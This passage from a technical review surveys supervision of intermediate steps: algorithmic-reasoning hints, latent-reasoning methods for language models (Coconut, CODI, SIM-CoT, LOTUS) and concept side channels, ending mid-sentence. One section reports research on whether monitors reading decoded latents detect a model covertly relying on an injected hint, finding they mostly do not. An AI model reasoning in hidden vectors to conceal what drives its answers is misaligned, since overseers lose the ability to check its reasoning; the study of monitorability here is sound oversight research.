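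Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that an algorithm's steps can be a poor fit for a neural network. Insertion sort is designed for a sequential machine and compares two numbers at a time, while a graph network updates all its nodes together. In the benchmark, the answer to a sorting problem is a pointer from each number to the one just before it in sorted order, so in principle the network could find every number's predecessor at once. Hints for insertion sort instead train it to compare the numbers sequentially, which is slower.

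They checked this by reading out the answer after every step. Without hints, the network had almost all of its final pointers after the first few steps. With hints, it filled them in more gradually, but the order it predicted as a hint often disagreed with the order it gave as its answer. It may have learned the hints as a separate task.

### When the form of the supervision hides the problem

Intermediate targets can also fail because they are too easy to predict. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies the path-star task, a small puzzle that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced in 2024. In this puzzle, several arms lead out from a central node. A language model gets the central node, the node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the connections. It has to write out that arm from the centre to the end.

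In one of Frydenlund's examples, the correct arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The only hard part is choosing 12, because the model has to trace the arm back from 2 to find which neighbour of 29 leads there. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct previous node at every step, so to predict 6 it only has to find the connection that starts at 12. It can find 59 the same way, and the last node, 2, is already in the question.

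Most of the targets therefore train the model to look up a single connection, and only one trains it to trace the arm. Models trained this way choose the correct arm no more often than chance, even on a graph with nine nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan took this failure as a sign that training models to predict the next word is poorly suited to planning. Frydenlund disagrees, because small changes to the task make it learnable with much the same training.

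The simplest change is to reverse the order. If the model first writes the arm from the end to the centre, every step is still a lookup, but now the lookups lead to the node it needs. The nodes it has to write are the same, and the model learns the task easily. Frydenlund considers this too specific to the puzzle to be informative, and tests several more general changes:

- hiding some of the earlier nodes during training, so the model has to follow more than one connection at a time
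- training the model at each step to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm in order, instead of predicting only the next one
- training on branching trees and testing on the original graphs
- choosing the target from anywhere on the arm, so that some training examples need only a short search
- mixing arms of different lengths

All of these worked on at least some small graphs. Frydenlund attributes this to their breaking the search into smaller searches of the same kind, which the original targets did not do. Preventing the lookup was not necessary, since the model could still use it when targets or lengths varied. Extra intermediate output did not help unless it broke up the search. When models first had to list the two ends of every arm, only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task.

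None of the general methods worked reliably as graphs grew, and the experiments covered only graphs with two to five arms of up to 15 nodes each. The experiments show that a model can learn the task, but not that this kind of training is a good way to teach search. Frydenlund also finds that every successful method breaks up the task, but can't explain why this is necessary.

### Following the steps or finding a shortcut

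Engineers may want a network not only to give correct answers but to follow a particular algorithm, so that they can read its intermediate states and trust it on larger problems. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) tests whether the benchmark's standard network follows the intended algorithm when trained with hints.

They found that the loss on the final answer fell quickly, while the hint loss hardly improved. They then applied the answer decoder to the network's vectors after every step, for 64 lists of 16 numbers. Half of the decoded lists were fully sorted after four steps, whereas the real algorithm needed 14 or 15. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and regard it as a shortcut.

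Their training curves cover only 1,000 updates. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for up to 10,000 and saw a hint-trained network build its answer more gradually, so longer training might reduce the problem. Poor hint predictions are also ambiguous evidence of what a network has computed. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes a breadth-first search network whose answers were very good even though its predicted steps soon departed from the algorithm's. The paper suggests that the network may have tracked the right states internally but failed to decode them into hints.

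To prevent shortcuts, *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) makes each node choose from a fixed list of states after every step and supervises every change of state. The networks handle numerical values separately. They got perfect test scores on several algorithms, and because there are only finitely many states, one can prove that a trained network is correct for any input. A year earlier, the same researchers had argued for dropping hints, but that paper aimed to let the network find whatever solution suited it, while the 2024 paper aims to make the network match a given algorithm exactly.

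Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort. Each number has one of six roles, such as "the number now being inserted" or "no role at present", and the network rounds its vectors to one of these roles after every step. The numbers form a chain, so a value can move only one place at a time. The network receives the result of each comparison between neighbours, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers.

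After training on lists of 16 numbers, this network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly, but it needed one more auxiliary loss. When a number reaches its place, the algorithm moves on to the next one, and that information has to reach nodes elsewhere in the chain. An extra node collects it from the whole chain and passes it to all the others. Without training that node with a label for whether the current insertion had finished, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. The information was available in its inputs, but the other losses did not train the network to use it.

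This success depended on a great deal of prior knowledge, because the designers supplied the roles, the chain, the comparisons and the extra label. As Mylonas and Spyropoulos say, insertion sort already solves the problem exactly. Their network is more useful as a test of how much guidance a network needs to execute an algorithm faithfully.

### Fitting every hint

A network can also reproduce all its hints and still have learned the wrong rule. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, October 2026) reports on networks trained to perform breadth-first search, where the hint is the set of nodes that the search has reached so far. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected, because it marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One network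 made no mistakes until step 16 of a 1,024-node graph, and by step 17 it had marked every node as reached.

The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and none needed more than eight steps, so the hints tested the network only on short searches. The hints also supervised only the set of reached nodes, while the network carried an unsupervised vector for each node from step to step (a later section covers such side channels). When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset these vectors every four steps but kept the set of reached nodes, five of the six failing networks worked correctly.

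Another input, the number of connections each node has, triggered the failures. On dense graphs this number was at the high end of what the network had seen in training, and it gradually pushed the vectors towards values that the decoder mapped to "reached". Holding the input at a typical value removed every failure, and so did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. Neither change required more detailed hints.

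These remedies worked for one design. Some of the benchmark's own networks, which don't receive the number of connections, failed in a similar way from a fixed step onward on both sparse and dense graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore recommend testing on deep graphs as well as checking whether each input stays within its training range.

### When hints help

Whether hints help depends more on whether the network has to go through the supervised states to reach the answer than on the choice of algorithm, since insertion sort appears among both the failures and the successes. In the standard benchmark, every number can exchange messages with every other, so the network can sort without following insertion sort, and the hint loss competes with that quicker solution. In the chain, values can only move one place at a time, so the network can't use the quicker solution, and the hints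 describe the kind of computation it has to do anyway.

The hints also have to train the network to do something the answer requires. Parity targets do this because the network combines values at each step the same way it does for the final answer. In the path-star task, looking up the next node gives no practice in tracing an arm back from its end, so the forward targets mostly don't meet this requirement.

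On this account, hints should help most with algorithms that have long chains of dependent steps and no obvious parallel solution. *FloydNet* (2026) offers some support. Hints improved its results on six named algorithms but not on most of the others. The six include depth-first search, in which each move depends on the record of earlier moves, and at least three algorithms that fill in a table by combining earlier entries. However, predicting hints takes extra memory, so the networks with hints had 8 layers while those without had 32 to 80. The hints may therefore have helped on more tasks than the comparison shows.

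Researchers also don't know how many intermediate targets a network needs. In the parity proof, the number of targets grows in proportion to the length of the input, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number could give a similar advantage. Leaving out just one target can matter. The insertion-sort network had labels for every role and value, but it still failed without the label that marked the end of an insertion.

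## Supervising the hidden reasoning steps of language models

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out readable intermediate steps before the answer. In latent reasoning, a model carries its intermediate results forward as vectors instead. Researchers have tried to keep these vectors readable by supervising each one with the written step it replaces.

### How latent reasoning works

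To write a word, a language model computes a vector, called the last hidden state, at the last position in the text. The model's output layer turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, looks up the vector that stands for it, and feeds that vector back in as the next input. Latent reasoning skips the choice of a token and feeds back the hidden state itself, sometimes slightly transformed. After a number of these steps, usually fixed in advance, the model writes its answer as usual.

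In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) use the example of Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. The model must work out how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend. A model that writes its reasoning would produce 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70, while a latent reasoning model produces a few vectors and then "70".

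Hidden reasoning appeals to developers mainly because it can take less computation. A model has to run once for every token it writes, and many reasoning models write thousands of tokens per question. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most of those tokens only keep the text grammatical and coherent. A hidden state can also hold more information than a single token, as with the vectors that agents exchange, so it might keep a second promising way to continue as well as the first.

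When a model reasons in vectors instead of text, people lose a record they can check. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but users and automated monitors still learn a lot from it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds that unreliable methods for reading the vectors could make matters worse, because auditors might watch the wrong features and miss the computation that causes harm.

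### Coconut and CODI

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and others introduced in 2024, starts with a model that writes all its reasoning steps. Each stage of training then replaces one more written step with latents (the fed-back vectors), until only the answer is left in words. The loss covers only the remaining text. CODI, by Zhenyi Shen and others (2025), trains one model as both a teacher that writes out its steps and a student that uses latents instead. An auxiliary loss pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's at the same point.

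Neither design determines which latent should hold which step. In Carmen's problem, the first latent could hold 30, 40 or some mixture of the two.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that this freedom can make training unstable. Coconut's accuracy generally improved as they increased the number of latents from one to four, but with five it fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed model, the latents had become nearly identical. When the researchers passed them through the output layer, they got mostly numbers and almost no operators such as plus and minus.

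### SIM-CoT

SIM-CoT adds a loss for each latent to either Coconut or CODI. One training step on Carmen's problem goes like this:

1. The model reads the question, and its last hidden state becomes the first latent, z₁. The program appends z₁ to the input and runs the model again to get z₂, and continues up to z_K. The researchers choose K in advance.
2. A second language model, the auxiliary decoder, receives z₁ without the question and has to write the first step, 10 × 3 = 30. It then has to write 5 × 8 = 40 from z₂ and 30 + 40 = 70 from z₃.
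3. The main model writes the answer, using the question and all the latents.
4. The training program adds up the decoder's errors and the errors in the answer, and adjusts both models.

If y_{k,t} is token t of written step k, the two losses are

L_step = −Σ log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, earlier tokens of step k)

L = λ_step L_step + λ_lm L_ans

The sum in the first line runs over every token of every step, and L_ans is the usual loss for writing the answer. Gradients from L_step pass through the decoder into each latent and then into the main model. After training, engineers can delete the decoder without affecting the answers, so the finished model is as fast as one trained without it.

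The decoder is therefore a side head, but unlike the deliberately small heads on Guan and colleagues' robot, it is a complete language model. In training it also receives the correct earlier tokens of the step, so once it has "10 × 3 =", it can work out 30 without z₁. The latent z₁ has to supply the 10, the 3 and the multiplication, but the loss can be low even if the main model never calculated 30 at that point. When a person reads "10 × 3 = 30" from the decoder, the decoder may have done the arithmetic itself.

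When Wei and colleagues tried larger decoders with a one-billion-parameter main model, accuracy fell slightly. This fits the argument for small heads, although the drop could have other causes.

### Accuracy and stability

Wei and colleagues trained their models on GSM8k-Aug, a set of 385,000 school mathematics problems with solutions written as equations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the matching test set. The first column of results is for models trained to answer immediately, and the last is for models that write out their steps.

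| Model | No steps | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | – | – | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | – | – | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

The step loss helped Coconut a great deal and CODI much less. Even the 3.4-point gain over CODI on the 1B model is probably too high, because other teams have measured better results for CODI. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested the developers' released versions of both methods and measured 55.5% for CODI and 56.1% for SIM-CoT. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar half-point difference on the 1B model.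 On GPT-2, SIM-CoT scored 1.4 points lower than CODI.

Some of the gain over Coconut may also be achievable without supervising the latents. Cui and colleagues mixed examples from earlier stages of Coconut's training into the later stages, so that the model kept training on partly written solutions. This raised GPT-2's accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

Wei and colleagues report that SIM-CoT's training stayed stable with up to 16 latent vectors, while Coconut's collapsed. On the larger models, however, latent reasoning still scored well below written reasoning, by 9.2 points at 3B and 7.6 at 8B. On three other sets of mathematics problems, the 8B model did better with SIM-CoT than with written steps, averaging 65.2% compared with 62.6%.

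### LOTUS

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) closed most of that gap at 3B parameters with a different design, called LOTUS. For the Llama models, LOTUS reserves 150 positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, one for each reasoning step. The model processes all 150 positions together, whereas SIM-CoT has to produce its latents one after another. It then adds the results to the positions' starting vectors and runs again, for six rounds.

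After the last round, LOTUS uses the model's own output layer, rather than a separate decoder, to turn each of the 150 vectors into token probabilities, and the loss compares these with the written steps. The first vector in the first block should give "10", the next "×", and so on. The loss supplies no earlier tokens, so if each number and symbol is one token, the fifth vector must give "30" on its own. To answer the question, the model uses the vectors directly and never picks any of these tokens.

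Fan and colleagues compared this with a variant, LOTUS-aux, in which an auxiliary decoder reads each block and writes its step, as in SIM-CoT. They say the decoder can learn how each token depends on the ones before it, which the direct loss ignores, but the step loss then bypasses the output layer that produces the answer. They add that the decoder trains on correct earlier tokens, which it won't have when someone uses it to read a latent. The table shows accuracy on the same test set as before.

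| Model | LOTUS | LOTUS-aux | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3 | 55.4 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.0 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 71.5 |

Using a decoder did not affect accuracy on the 3B model but lowered it on the smaller models. The GPT-2 result for LOTUS-aux varied a lot between training runs.

The step loss accounts for most of the improvement over SIM-CoT at 3B. The same looped design scored 63.3% when trained with a loss on the answer alone, about a point above SIM-CoT, and supervising the latents added 6.7 points. LOTUS took 133 milliseconds for its latent steps, compared with 339 for writing equations. When the training solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with almost the same accuracy.

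Fan and colleagues also measured how well the written steps could be read from the latents. In LOTUS, the most probable token was correct 70.9% of the time. The decoder in LOTUS-aux got 84.3% right when given the correct earlier tokens, but only 64.5% when it continued from its own output. Almost 20 points of its apparent success in reading the latents therefore depended on being given those tokens.

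Neither loss produced readable latents by itself. The share of correct tokens was 9.4% with the answer loss alone and 9.1% with the step loss alone. The second figure is surprising because the step loss trains this kind of reading. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the absence of the answer loss, which links the blocks to one another and to the answer.

The latents also held information beyond what their labels defined. Some problems have a second valid solution with different intermediate numbers. Numbers that appeared only in a solution the model had not trained on were among the five most probable tokens at some position 64% of the time. This is leakage in the sense used for concept units, though here the extra information belongs to a valid solution.

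### Latents trained to match part of an image

Written steps are a poor target when the useful information is visual. *Lantern* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to alternate between words and latents. For example, when asked which game is on a screen, the model might write that it needs to find the title, produce a block of eight latents, and then write its conclusion.

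The training data includes a box around the part of each image that matters for the question. The model's frozen vision encoder computes vectors for that region, and the program averages them into eight target vectors. The auxiliary loss is the squared distance between these targets and the model's eight latents. The model never receives the box, so it has to infer what the region contains.

People know what the box means because they can look at that part of the picture, but they can't directly read the targets, which are a teacher's vectors. Someone could find which part of the image has the encoder vector closest to a latent. That might show where the latent's information came from, but not whether it represents the letters of the title, their colour or the shape of the screen. Viveiros and colleagues leave methods for visualising the latents to future work.

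Even this connection can weaken in the second stage of training, when the model learns by reinforcement. Viveiros and colleagues remove the loss that tied the latents to the image region so that the latents can become more useful for the task. The model is rewarded for correct answers and for using the required format, which includes a latent block. Nothing in this reward preserves the latents' earlier meaning, so it can drift, as agents' words do during self-play.

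The results give some support to that decision. After the first stage, the model with latents did about as well on questions like those in training as a model that trained on the same data but reasoned only in text (0.81 against 0.80). It was better at locating objects (0.52 against 0.45) and worse at judging their relative positions (0.68 against 0.72). After reinforcement learning, it was slightly better at judging relative positions (0.81 against 0.80) and still better at locating objects. The original model had also scored 0.81 on relative positions before this training, so the gain there only recovered what the first stage had lost.

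### Whether the answer depends on the latents

A decoded step can't explain an answer that the model would have given without it. Cui and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the latents by adding random noise to the latents just before the model wrote its answer. The noise was about a hundred times as large as the latents. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B on the school mathematics problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories ("Every sterpus is a zumpus"). For the model with written steps, they added the noise to the last token before the answer.

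| Training | Mathematics | Mathematics with noise | Logic | Logic with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Written steps | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

On the logic puzzles, the models' answers hardly depended on their latents, even when each latent was trained with its own loss. SIM-CoT's decoder could therefore write out a perfect chain of categories for a puzzle even though the model had reached its answer some other way.

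On mathematics, the step loss seems to have made the 1B model rely more on its latents. CODI's score with noise is close to the 28.8% that Wei and colleagues measured for a model trained to answer immediately, while SIM-CoT's is far lower. But noise this large can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the information it destroys, so a high score with noise is better evidence that a model doesn't rely on its latents than a low score is that it does. With GPT-2, the two methods' scores with noise were close, at 8.9% for CODI and 7.1% for SIM-CoT.

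Dilgren and Wiegreffe got a similar result without adding noise, by making Coconut and CODI models answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latents. They then trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with latents, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic puzzles, direct answers scored within half a point of latent reasoning. The advantage that earlier researchers credited to the latents therefore probably came from training on written solutions.

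Cui and colleagues also report that closer supervision has a drawback, because the latents keep fewer possible solutions open. They had each GPT-2 model answer every problem 100 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Their improved version of Coconut gave an average of 15.8 different answers, while CoLaR, which trains latents to match averages of the vectors for several written tokens, gave 3.2. SIM-CoT doesn't fit this pattern well. It gave 13.6, slightly more than CODI's 13.0, so supervising each step doesn't necessarily reduce variety.

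### Whether a decoded step describes the computation

Latents can be readable even without a training loss on the individual steps, so SIM-CoT's decoder is not the only reason people can read numbers from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed the latents of Coconut and CODI models through the output layer and kept the ten most probable tokens for each. In Carmen's problem, the top tokens for three of the latents were 30, 40 and 70. A search program then worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared before its result. For problems the models had solved correctly, the program found a complete known solution up to 65% to 93% of the time.

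With ten candidates per latent and mostly small numbers, some matches could arise by chance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method is more convincing because it doesn't need a known solution. They propose the steps that a latent might encode, change the question, and check whether the latent's tokens change as those steps imply. They found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which are usually the answers an auditor would care about most.

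Both methods show what the latents contain, but not whether the answer depends on it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes an interchange intervention that tests this on short chains of operations. The researchers paired problems with the same last input but different intermediate results, so that the answers differed too. They copied the activations at one latent position from the second problem of each pair into the first. This switched the model's answer to that of the second problem in 80.1% of cases at the first latent, 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and 0% at the sixth.

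The intermediate result therefore affected the answer, but only through the early positions. Someone who decoded the right step from the sixth latent would be reading a value that didn't affect the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also reports that removing early latents harms performance. In another test, moving a whole sequence of latents from one problem to another shifted the model's answer towards the donor problem's. This suggests that the sequence carries usable results, but moving all the latents at once can't show which step each one performs.

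A direct test of SIM-CoT's decoder would combine the two approaches. Suppose the decoder writes 5 × 8 = 40 from Carmen's second latent. An engineer could replace that latent with one from another problem that decodes to 5 × 6 = 30, then have the model recompute the third latent. If the decoded text describes what the latent does, the answer should change from 70 to 60. If the answer stays at 70, the model doesn't use what the decoder writes. A change to 60 would still leave some doubt, because *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* notes that an intervention can push a model into unfamiliar states or be compatible with several explanations.

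### Monitoring a model through its latents

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether decoded latents are useful in practice by using them to detect when a model relies on a hint. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020" to a question. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The hint was always the correct answer, because a wrong one would usually have been obvious from the model's reply. The original models used hints at very different rates, and some didn't benefit from them at all, so the researchers first trained the models to use hints.

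When models wrote out their mathematics, their answer disagreed with their last calculation in 79% of the cases where they relied on a hint, compared with 4% of the others. To test whether text decoded from the latents would reveal the same contradiction, Ferreira and colleagues trained language models as monitors that read either the answer alone or the answer with the decoded text. They also trained a probe on the model's activations at the answer. The table gives the monitors' scores on datasets they were not trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

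| What the monitor reads | CODI, mathematics | SIM-CoT, mathematics | CODI, social questions | SIM-CoT, social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Latents through the output layer | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Text from SIM-CoT's decoder | – | 0.74 | – | 0.63 |
| Activations at the answer | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The decoder's text did not really help on either kind of question. Passing the latents through the output layer worked better on mathematics. On problems like those in training, it brought both latent models up to the level of written reasoning, while the decoder's text was again no better than the answer alone. The model's activations at the answer were usually the best source, except for SIM-CoT on unfamiliar social questions, where the probe did little better than chance.

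On common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced sentences beginning "People ..." for every latent. Many different explanations can support the same common-sense answer, and if a latent contains little information about which one to write, a decoder can do best by using a common opening. On mathematics problems, its text was more varied and often included numbers from the right calculation, but it was noisy and repetitive.

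This is evidence against assuming that a loss on every step makes a model easier to monitor. It doesn't prove that the decoded steps were false, since a true description of the arithmetic might still not reveal whether a hint influenced the answer. The study also used only one model, with a billion parameters, and a behaviour that the researchers had trained into it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest training some latents specifically to reveal the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

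## Side channels for what the labels leave out

A list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters for a task, unlike a worked solution to a sum, which includes every number the answer depends on. Engineers who want accuracy as well as readable concepts often add a *side channel*, an unsupervised path that carries other information alongside the concepts. This makes the network more accurate, but people can no longer trace all its answers to named concepts.

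### The cost of a missing concept

Suppose three bits, c₁, c₂ and c₃, are set by independent fair coin flips. The right answer is c₂ when c₁ is 0, and c₃ when c₁ is 1. The engineers have labels only for c₁ and c₂, and the message contains exactly those two bits. When c₁ is 0, the network can copy c₂ and always be right. When c₁ is 1, the message contains no information about the answer, so any guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%, however large the network is.

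A side channel that carries c₃ raises this to 100%. But when c₁ is 1, as it is for half of all inputs, the answer is now a copy of an unnamed signal. Someone who reads the two concepts can then tell that the network used the side channel, but not why the answer was 0 or 1.

The task loss doesn't favour this side channel over a worse one. If the side channel carried the final answer instead of c₃, accuracy would also be 100%. The final part of the network could then ignore both concepts, even if their units matched every label.

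### The main designs

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that existing designs share one structure. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, another computes the side channel from the same input, and a third computes the answer from both. The designs differ in what the side channel contains and how the third part uses it.

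The simplest side channel is a residual path, a list of unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts. The 500 extra numbers in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment formed a residual path.

A concept embedding model gives each concept two vectors, one for "yes" and one for "no", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

v = p·v_yes + (1 − p)·v_no

If the network gives a probability p of 0.9 that there is a pedestrian ahead, the controller receives 0.9 of the "pedestrian" vector plus 0.1 of the "no pedestrian" vector. A person can correct the concept by setting p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two. But the network computes both vectors afresh from each image, so either can also carry the state of the road or anything else that helps. The unlabelled information has no separate channel and is mixed into the vectors named after the concepts. This may be why Skirzyński and colleagues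 measured almost twice as much leakage in this design as in a standard concept bottleneck.

Another design adds unlabelled units, called unsupervised concepts. For each image, the network also computes a weight for every unit, labelled or not, and the answer is the weighted sum of the units. People can read the weights, but nobody has labelled the reasons they change from image to image, so they are also part of the side channel. A simpler variant applies a fixed linear formula to the concepts and adds one number from the side channel.

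In a concept memory reasoner, the side channel only picks one of several learned logic rules, which the network then applies to the concepts. A person can read the rule, but the choice of rule can still convey information without a readable explanation. In the coin example, the rules could be "the answer is c₂", "the answer is 0" and "the answer is 1", and the choice between the last two would then convey c₃.

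Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is *functionally* interpretable if people can follow the last step of its computation, such as a weighted sum or a logic rule. It is *representation* interpretable if that step uses only inputs with known meanings. A model whose last step is a weighted sum that puts all its weight on a number with no known meaning is only functionally interpretable.

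A readable last step can increase the need for a side channel. Suppose the last step is linear and the answer is 1 only when exactly one of the concepts c₁ and c₂ is 1. The two concepts determine the answer completely, but no weighted sum of them separates the cases. The network can still solve the task if one side-channel number stands for "c₁ but not c₂" and another for "c₂ but not c₁". The side channel is needed here because the last step is too weak, even though no concept is missing.

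### Measuring and penalising reliance

Debot and Marra measure how much a network relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as an average over the training data. They call the fraction of answers that stay the same the Sidechannel Independence Score.

In the coin example, suppose the replacement value is always 0. If the side channel carried c₃, the answer stays the same whenever c₁ is 0 and in the half of the remaining cases where c₃ was already 0, so the score is 75%. If the side channel carried the finished answer, the score is 50%. The score therefore distinguishes the better side channel from the worse one, which accuracy can't do. But it understates how often the network relies on the side channel, since half of the answers depend on c₃ and only a quarter change.

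The example also shows a limit on what any penalty can achieve. The network can't exceed 75% accuracy here with its side channel switched off. If the full network is perfectly accurate, its answers must therefore change on at least 25% of inputs when the channel is switched off, so its independence score can't exceed 75%. Each further point of independence lowers accuracy by at least one point.

Researchers have tried several kinds of penalty, which address different problems. One penalises statistical dependence between the side channel and the concepts, to stop the side channel from repeating them. The finished answer agrees with c₂ three times out of four, so this penalty would discourage the network from sending it. The bit c₃ is independent of both concepts, so it incurs no penalty, however much the network relies on it. A penalty on linear dependence alone also misses some repetition.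 For example, a number that is 1 only when exactly one of c₁ and c₂ is 1 has zero covariance with each of them, although the two together determine it.

A second method, dropout, disconnects the side channel at random during training, so the network gets practice at answering from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra instead add the disagreement itself to the loss:

L = L_task + α L_concept + β D

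D measures how much the side channel changes the probabilities the network gives, and β sets the weight of that change.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on photographs of celebrities, where the listed attributes don't determine the answer, and on adding pairs of handwritten digits, where the concepts are enough to determine it. Networks trained for accuracy alone relied heavily on their side channels, even for addition, which a sufficiently flexible last step can do without one. With the new penalty, networks with a flexible last step stopped using the side channel for addition and stayed accurate. Networks whose last step was in effect linear could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The concept memory reasoner should have been flexible enough, but it achieved both only after Debot and Marra changed how it learns its rules.

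On the photographs, the penalty gave engineers a range of compromises instead of one best setting, and some of them barely reduced accuracy. A linear model that classified faces as young or not was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% accurate without it, and the penalty moved much of the model's weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Dropout raised independence only until any further increase would have reduced accuracy. The penalty also made the networks respond more to corrected concepts.

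The score compares two answers based on the same concept units, so it can't detect unlabelled information inside those units. Debot and Marra assume that engineers have already dealt with such leakage. But if engineers train the whole network jointly, a penalty on the side channel could make leakage worse, because the decimals of the concept units would become the easiest remaining route for c₃.

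### How Steerling-8B divides a hidden state

The company Guide Labs built a side channel into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is full, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right.

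For each position in the text, the model's ordinary layers compute a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In a standard model the linear output layer would score every token directly from h, but Steerling-8B first rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the learned vectors for 33,732 supervised concepts, where each weight is the concept's activation, between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which have no labels. The last part is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The model therefore has two side channels, û and ε, and only û is divided into units.

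By the definition of ε, the three parts always add up to h. If nothing else intervened, the output layer would receive exactly what it receives in an ordinary model, and the division would only be another way of writing h. The division is meaningful only to the extent that training moves the useful information out of ε. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the residual out of the later model too, but kept it because the model was clearly less capable without it.

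### Labels for a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Madsen and colleagues generated one automatically. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million *chunks*, mostly passages of about 150 to 256 tokens, and had a language model describe each chunk with short tags. They grouped 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded the incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks. Most concepts are topics, but the list also has about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment.

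This grounding signal is much less exact than a simulator's record. The smaller model's labels for chunks it had not trained on scored an average of 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The language model that wrote the original tags also gave these scores. People who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher, so the model doesn't seem to have been too generous.

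### The four losses

Training lowers the sum of four losses, each with its own multiplier:

- The *language modelling loss* penalises wrong guesses for the blanked-out tokens. The model makes these guesses from the three-part sum.
- The *concept loss* compares the activations of the supervised concepts with the labels.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the discovered concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts. The better they do this, the less is left for the residual.
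- The *independence loss* penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts don't repeat the supervised ones. It is a linear measure, with the blind spot described above.

Each label applies to a whole chunk, but the model computes an activation for each token. The concept loss has to account for this mismatch, which didn't arise with the pedestrian unit. A chunk about football may contain only one or two words related to football, and the label doesn't show which.

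Madsen and colleagues treat each activation as the probability that the concept occurs at that token, and compute the probability that it occurs at least once. Suppose a chunk has three blanked-out tokens, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "football". The probability that the concept occurs at none of them is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the value for the chunk is

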